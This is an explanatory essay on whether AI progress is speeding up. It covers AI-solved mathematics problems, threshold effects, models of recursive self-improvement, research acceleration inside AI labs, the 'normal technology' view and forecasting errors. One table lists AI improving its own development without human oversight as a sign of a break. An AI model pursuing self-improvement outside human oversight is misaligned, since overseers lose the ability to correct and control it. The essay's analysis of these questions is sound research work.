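At that step the machine replaced the researcher, although people had posed the question and spent decades explaining why it mattered. People also helped write up ten results that OpenAI announced before the October release, preparing the manuscripts with the same model that had found the arguments, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. It is hard to tell how much people contributed to the October papers, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of them.

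According to Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, a user now needs to do little more than give the model a link to an open problem, perhaps add a few words of encouragement, and wait an hour or two. The user still has to choose the problem, but a published list makes that easy.

### How steady progress can produce sudden results

Spending on AI did not change suddenly in mid-2026. Bogaart and her colleagues at Epoch AI report that the computing capacity of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Results can still change suddenly if they depend on passing a threshold. In chess, for example, a steady rise in computers' ratings took them from near-certain defeat to near-certain victory.

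Suppose the difficulty of 100 open problems follows a bell curve, and an AI system's ability rises by one standard deviation every six months. The system solves any problem whose difficulty is below its ability.

| Ability compared with the average problem | Problems solved so far | New in the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 2 | 2 |
| 1 below | 16 | 14 |
| Equal | 50 | 34 |
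| 1 above | 84 | 34 |
| 2 above | 98 | 14 |

The growth in ability never speeds up, yet the number of new solutions goes from 2 to 34 within a year. A mathematician who saw only the solutions would probably think a revolution happened that year.

Cost creates a second threshold. Leech and colleagues give a very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 in computing for each of OpenAI's standard results. If every attempt cost that much, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A company will pay that for hundreds of results, but it wouldn't have a few years ago, when the same attempts would have produced almost nothing. So the number of attempts rises with the success rate, and the number of solutions grows faster than either.

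The record in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ability accelerated, even though output changed enormously. A measure that registers partial progress at every level would be better evidence. Both scores in TasteVal do this, but only one has a clear break.

### AI that improves AI

Growth could also speed up because AI does part of the research that produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

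The argument shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a doubling in the quality of AI software also doubles the speed of AI research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and infinitely many would fit into four years. If each needs three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better.

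The history of chipmaking gives some support to the second case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Moore's law held for so long because the semiconductor industry kept adding researchers.

AI research also requires chips to run experiments. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before would spend most of their time waiting. Jaffe and Sherburn's result matters to the argument because choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as having twice as many chips.

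They put their estimate into a model from *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress sustains itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raises research effort by about 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues had estimated a gain of only about 9%. Choosing experiments better adds a second effect, also about 15% per point, which applies to the share of spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. With both effects, progress sustains itself over most of the model's plausible range.

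That conclusion assumes that people do none of the research. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments account for more than about 30% of spending. As in Nordhaus's model of the economy, most of the effect depends on replacing people rather than helping them.

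The new estimate also changes the results of a second model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The chance that better research judgement alone would set off ever faster progress rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for AI far beyond human ability moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn describe these figures as naive extrapolations. The figures depend on a trend less than a year old continuing, and on skills TasteVal doesn't measure improving just as quickly.

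Outsiders can't easily check how much AI already speeds up research inside AI companies. METR had unusually good access when it investigated this at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

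Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI performs. That figure would help, but AI could perform a large share of the research without speeding it up much, because the work that people still do limits the pace, as in Licklider's working day.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known recent case for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. Electric motors took decades to raise factory productivity much, because owners first had to redesign their buildings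 and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, with adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and many people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI.

The mathematical results of 2026 are only weak evidence against this view of the economy. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October papers. He expects that mathematicians who understood all 372 could do many new things with the ideas, some of them useful, but understanding them takes people time, though he adds that this could be left to AI as well. AI has also had only a small effect on productivity statistics so far.

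The argument that slow adoption limits AI's effects applies less well to research. A mathematical proof needs no factory, retrained staff or customers, and a computer can check it, so a better method can produce a finished result with little delay. AI research has some of the same advantages. If AI can speed up AI research, slow adoption elsewhere would not hold that research back, although shortages of chips and electricity might.

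In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) treats AI as partly a continuation of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, each of which automated another task and opened it to more people. He finds no true singularity in history, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed, such as the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because "eventually" sets no time limit, and almost any change that people survived would count as absorbed.

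He also proposes five tests for a real break, which are more useful than the historical comparison:

| What would suggest a break | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple models stop predicting performance across many fields | Some forecasts failed badly, but the computing supply grew steadily |
| AI materially improves its own development without human oversight | AI does research, but the evidence on how much it speeds up progress is mostly secret |
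| Harm grows faster than oversight | Growth statistics cannot answer this |
| Computing, energy and data stop being limits | Computing is still scarce, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" |
| Institutions have months instead of years to adapt | True for some mathematicians, not yet for the economy |

Makrehchi gives no numbers for these tests, so two people could agree on the evidence and still disagree about the result. He expects AI to be manageable in most uses but to carry a small risk of something much more disruptive.

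### How forecasters did

A break should make forecasts based on the earlier trend too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

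The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the figure was $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he also greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. He predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Their ratio of right answers to wrong ones was 33 times what he had predicted.

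Forecasts that turned out too low don't prove a break, because forecasters may have allowed for a slowdown that never came instead of extending the trend. They also read one another's work and shared many assumptions, so many similar mistakes may be no stronger evidence than one. The two examples differ in a way that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Revenue, which depends on customers changing what they buy, reached the forecast level about half a year early, while the test score, which depends only on the model, was nearly perfect when forecasters had expected a third of the marks.
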